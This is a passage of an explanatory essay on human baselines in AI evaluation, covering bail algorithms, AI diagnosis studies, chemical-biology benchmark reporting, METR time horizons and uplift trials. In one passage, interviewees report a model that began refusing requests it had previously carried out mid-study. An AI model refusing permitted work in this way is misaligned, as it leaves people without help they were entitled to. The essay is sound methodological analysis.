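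Danser and colleagues offer a second explanation, which is more troubling for the whole comparison. They estimate that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, and that the rest would behave the same whatever the judge decided. In the error rates above, cash bail counts as a correct decision when a defendant pays it and is then rearrested, even though it prevented nothing. If the estimate is right, even a perfect forecast could have done little for public safety in Dane County. The researchers call both explanations their best guess.

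### Scores and individual judges

Judges in other courts have responded more strongly to algorithms. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. One likely reason is that a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice has less to fear if the release goes wrong. If so, the tool changes decisions without improving anyone's predictions, and comparing its accuracy with the judge's would miss this effect.

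Judges also differ in how well they use their freedom to ignore a tool. In a 2025 study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Angelova and colleagues found that some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a weak predictor of whether someone will return to court. The sample is small, but the findings suggest that telling every judge to follow the tool would improve decisions in some courtrooms and worsen them in others.

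## Language models compared with people

A human baseline should be easier to get for language models than for driving or court decisions, because researchers can give a doctor and a model the same case and mark both answers against the known diagnosis. They don't have to estimate unreported mistakes, as they do with drivers, or guess what a jailed defendant would have done if released. It is still hard to choose the people, decide what they may use while they work and, increasingly, find anyone who still works without AI.

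### Microsoft's diagnosis study

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft, compares physicians with MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose tests. The study uses 304 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series in which experts reason through unusually difficult diagnoses. For each case, a doctor or an AI reads a short summary and must request any other information, such as a blood count or a detail of the patient's history, from a second language model that has the full file. Tests and visits have a price, so the study measures cost as well as accuracy.

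MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's April 2025 model o3, correctly diagnosed 80% of cases at 20% lower cost than the physicians. When configured for maximum accuracy, it correctly diagnosed 85.5%. The physicians, 21 generalists from the US and the UK, averaged 20% on 56 cases. The researchers barred them from using search engines, reference works, colleagues or AI.

The result is good evidence that the system solves hard published cases far more often than generalists who work alone and from memory. A gap of 60 points is too wide to blame on chance or lenient marking. The model is also unlikely to have memorised the answers, since the 56 cases were the most recent in the collection.

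The result is much weaker evidence about what would happen in a hospital. A generalist who meets a patient like these looks things up, asks colleagues and refers the patient to a specialist, and the system would replace that whole process. Critics objected to the ban on outside help for this reason. Microsoft AI's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, had acknowledged the restriction and explained that the company wanted to measure raw human performance. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but The Decoder's *Microsoft’s MAI-DxO boosts AI diagnostic accuracy and cuts costs* reported "four times the diagnostic accuracy of experienced physicians", leaving out the researchers' word "generalist".

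An earlier study by Google researchers gives some idea of how much the ban mattered. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) used cases from the same journal series, but showed clinicians the whole case and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses. Each clinician worked first alone, then with either Google's language model or search and the usual references.

| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis among the ten |
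|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search and references | 44.4% |
| Clinicians with the language model | 51.7% |
| The language model alone | 59.1% |

Search closed more than a third of the gap between the clinicians and the model. Microsoft's physicians would probably also have scored above 20% with their usual tools, but Google's figures don't suggest that they would have come near 80%. The results also depend on the scoring rule. Google's model ranked the correct diagnosis first in only 29% of cases, half as often as it included the diagnosis anywhere in its list of ten.

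Microsoft's researchers also note that the journal's cases are rare and difficult by design, and that none of the patients is healthy or has an ordinary complaint. Even with better-equipped doctors, the study therefore couldn't show how often the system would suspect an exotic disease in someone with a cold, or order expensive tests to rule it out.

### Weak baselines and how developers report them

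NIST's AI specialists have complained that many evaluations lack a relevant human baseline, and that the baselines that do exist are often poor. *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines* (Wei et al., 2025) draws a checklist from the literature on measurement and AI evaluation and applies it to 115 human baselines in studies of language models and similar systems. It concludes that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support the common claim that a model is "superhuman". The failings include small samples, participants chosen for convenience, and human scores published with no measure of uncertainty.

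A small human sample can by itself make a comparison inconclusive. If five people average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the population average is about 51% to 89%. A model that scores 80% has beaten the average of these five people, but it may not beat the average of the population they came from.

Better reporting would at least let readers see such problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It covers the reporting, not the quality of the tests. Under STREAM, a developer that uses a human baseline should report who the people were, how it recruited them, what they scored and the conditions they worked under, and should explain any differences between their test and the model's. A developer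 without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and offer another comparison. The voluntary AI RMF contains no comparably detailed advice on reporting a human baseline.

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti checked three developers' reports against the STREAM standard in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three predated STREAM. For 16 of its 23 criteria, at least one report met the standard at least partly, but individual reports fell well short of that total.

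The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a specialist's level. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model outperformed the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

Their repair also had a flaw, which they disclose. On one test, the experts had to pick every correct answer, while the model had to pick only one. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the easier version, but on the harder one o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Comparing a model's score on the easier version with expert scores on the harder one therefore makes the model look better than it is.

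A weak human baseline makes a diagnostic product look better, but it makes a model look more dangerous on a test of dangerous knowledge, where a model that scores below the experts looks safer. A developer who wanted a reassuring result on such a test would choose the strongest experts available, and could defend that choice on scientific grounds. This is a good reason to ask for a description of the human participants in both kinds of study.

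### Human working time as a unit

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses people to measure how hard tasks are instead of comparing scores directly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that took anywhere from seconds to many hours. They then recorded which tasks each model could do. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. If *t* is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is roughly

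*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. This *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task in skilled-human working time that it completes half the time. It says nothing about how long the model itself takes.

A model's time horizon depends on which people are timed. METR tested this with a few real issues from its own code and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers. Both groups were competent, but the maintainers already knew the code. Dividing every *t* in the formula by some number divides *h* by the same number, so if those ratios held for every task, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes in contractor time would have one of between 3 and 12 minutes in maintainer time.

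METR chose most of its tasks to need little background knowledge, so the contractors are probably a fair comparison for the models on those tasks. The models' success on METR's own issues also fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. But a company thinking of replacing a maintainer should compare the model with the maintainer. The trend in the models' horizons is more reliable than their level, because if the ratio between the two groups' times is constant, using the maintainers' times would shrink every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged.

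In November 2026 METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour on the earlier tasks in March 2025. Human baselines are hard to collect for tasks this long because a single attempt at a 27-hour task takes more than three working days, and a usable average needs several attempts by people skilled enough to finish. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

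### Trials with and without AI

A time horizon describes a model working by itself. Researchers run uplift studies to measure how much a model helps a person. As in the Dane County bail trial, they usually decide at random who gets the AI, or which tasks people may use it for.

In a METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers could not easily distort the result.

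The developers took 19% longer to do the work with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected it to take 24% less time, and afterwards they still believed it had taken 20% less. An organization that surveyed its staff instead of comparing their results with unaided work would have wrongly concluded that AI made them faster.

The finding applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their code so well that they had little to learn from AI. METR therefore started a larger trial later that year. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) explains why METR no longer trusted that trial's results. Developers had to submit each task before learning whether they could use AI on it, and 30% to 50% of them said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour,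 which probably discouraged participation too.

The held-back tasks were probably those on which AI helped most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours unaided. With AI, six still take two hours and four take half an hour, so the ten take 14 hours instead of 20, a saving of 30%. If she submits only the six, the trial measures no saving. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because she holds back the other four before tasks are assigned.

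METR's raw estimates showed AI cutting working time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR thought the true reductions were probably larger. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once while doing something else, which made it unclear how many hours a task had taken.

### What the control group may use

In interviews for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies described what had gone wrong. Their studies had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and biology was the most common subject. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the findings may miss problems that companies see in their own studies.

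Some interviewees allowed control groups to use ordinary internet search, while others allowed human experts or different software. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI assistants, so any measured benefit depends on what the control group uses. A study that doesn't state what its control group used can't be compared with another.

Some people in control groups also cheat by using AI. This is harder to prevent than cheating in a drug trial, where patients usually can't get the drug, because anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 40% to 60%, and 30% of the control group use it. The control group then scores 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 46%, and the measured uplift is 14 points instead of 20. In a study of dangerous uses, that error makes the model look safer than it is. The interviewees suggested lending participants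 restricted laptops and offering an amnesty afterwards, so that researchers could drop the data of anyone who admitted to cheating.

Developers can also change the AI during a study. One interviewee's team saw a model start refusing requests it had previously carried out, and could not restore the older version. Participants change too, since a beginner may gain little from a chatbot today but a good deal after six months of practice. Participants also always know whether they have the AI, so their expectations may cause part of the effect.

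Paskov and colleagues also report a worry about baselines that move over time, which one interviewee compared to boiling a frog. Suppose people succeed at some harmful task 10% of the time with search alone, 20% with last year's model and 30% with this year's. A study that gives its control group last year's model will find 10 points of uplift. If the next model reaches 40%, a study comparing it with this year's model will also find 10 points. Each increase looks modest, but the success rate would then be four times what it was with search alone. Comparing with last year's model is the right way to decide whether one more release makes things worse, but measuring how much AI has added altogether requires a comparison with search.

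Standards for these studies are only now appearing. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, adapt rules from fields such as medicine and economics, and add a principle on transparency and repeatability. NIST followed on November 24, 2026, with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which announced the first public draft of a document on the subject, SP 2400-801. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, so the draft's advice is not final. A common rule for describing control groups would be especially useful, because without one, two careful studies of the same model may not be comparable.

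### Testing people and AI together

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to judging AI systems by whether they outperform people. Researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this steers developers towards systems that replace people, harming wages and human skills, and away from abilities that matter in joint work, such as asking a good question or admitting uncertainty. They cite research in which improving an AI's standalone accuracy made the human-AI team less effective, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong.

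It is hard to know how much benchmarks matter here compared with companies' wish to save on wages. The measurement argument doesn't depend on the answer, since a system's solo score doesn't measure how well people will work with it. Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo tests, which they consider essential for driverless cars. They propose cheap solo tests for screening, simulated teamwork during development, and trials with real people before deployment.

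Measuring a human-AI team still requires a human baseline. Kulveit and colleagues look for synergy, meaning that the team achieves something neither partner could alone, or does it significantly better. Checking for synergy means testing the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In Google's diagnosis study, clinicians with the model did much better than clinicians without it but worse than the model by itself, so the model gave them uplift without synergy. Had the researchers tested only the team and the model, they would have seen that the team did worse than the model but missed that the model helped the clinicians.

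METR found the unaided figure increasingly hard to collect, and simulated users can't easily supply it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest simulated users for quick tests, but warn that they probably show less fatigue and bias than real people, and a human baseline has to measure both.
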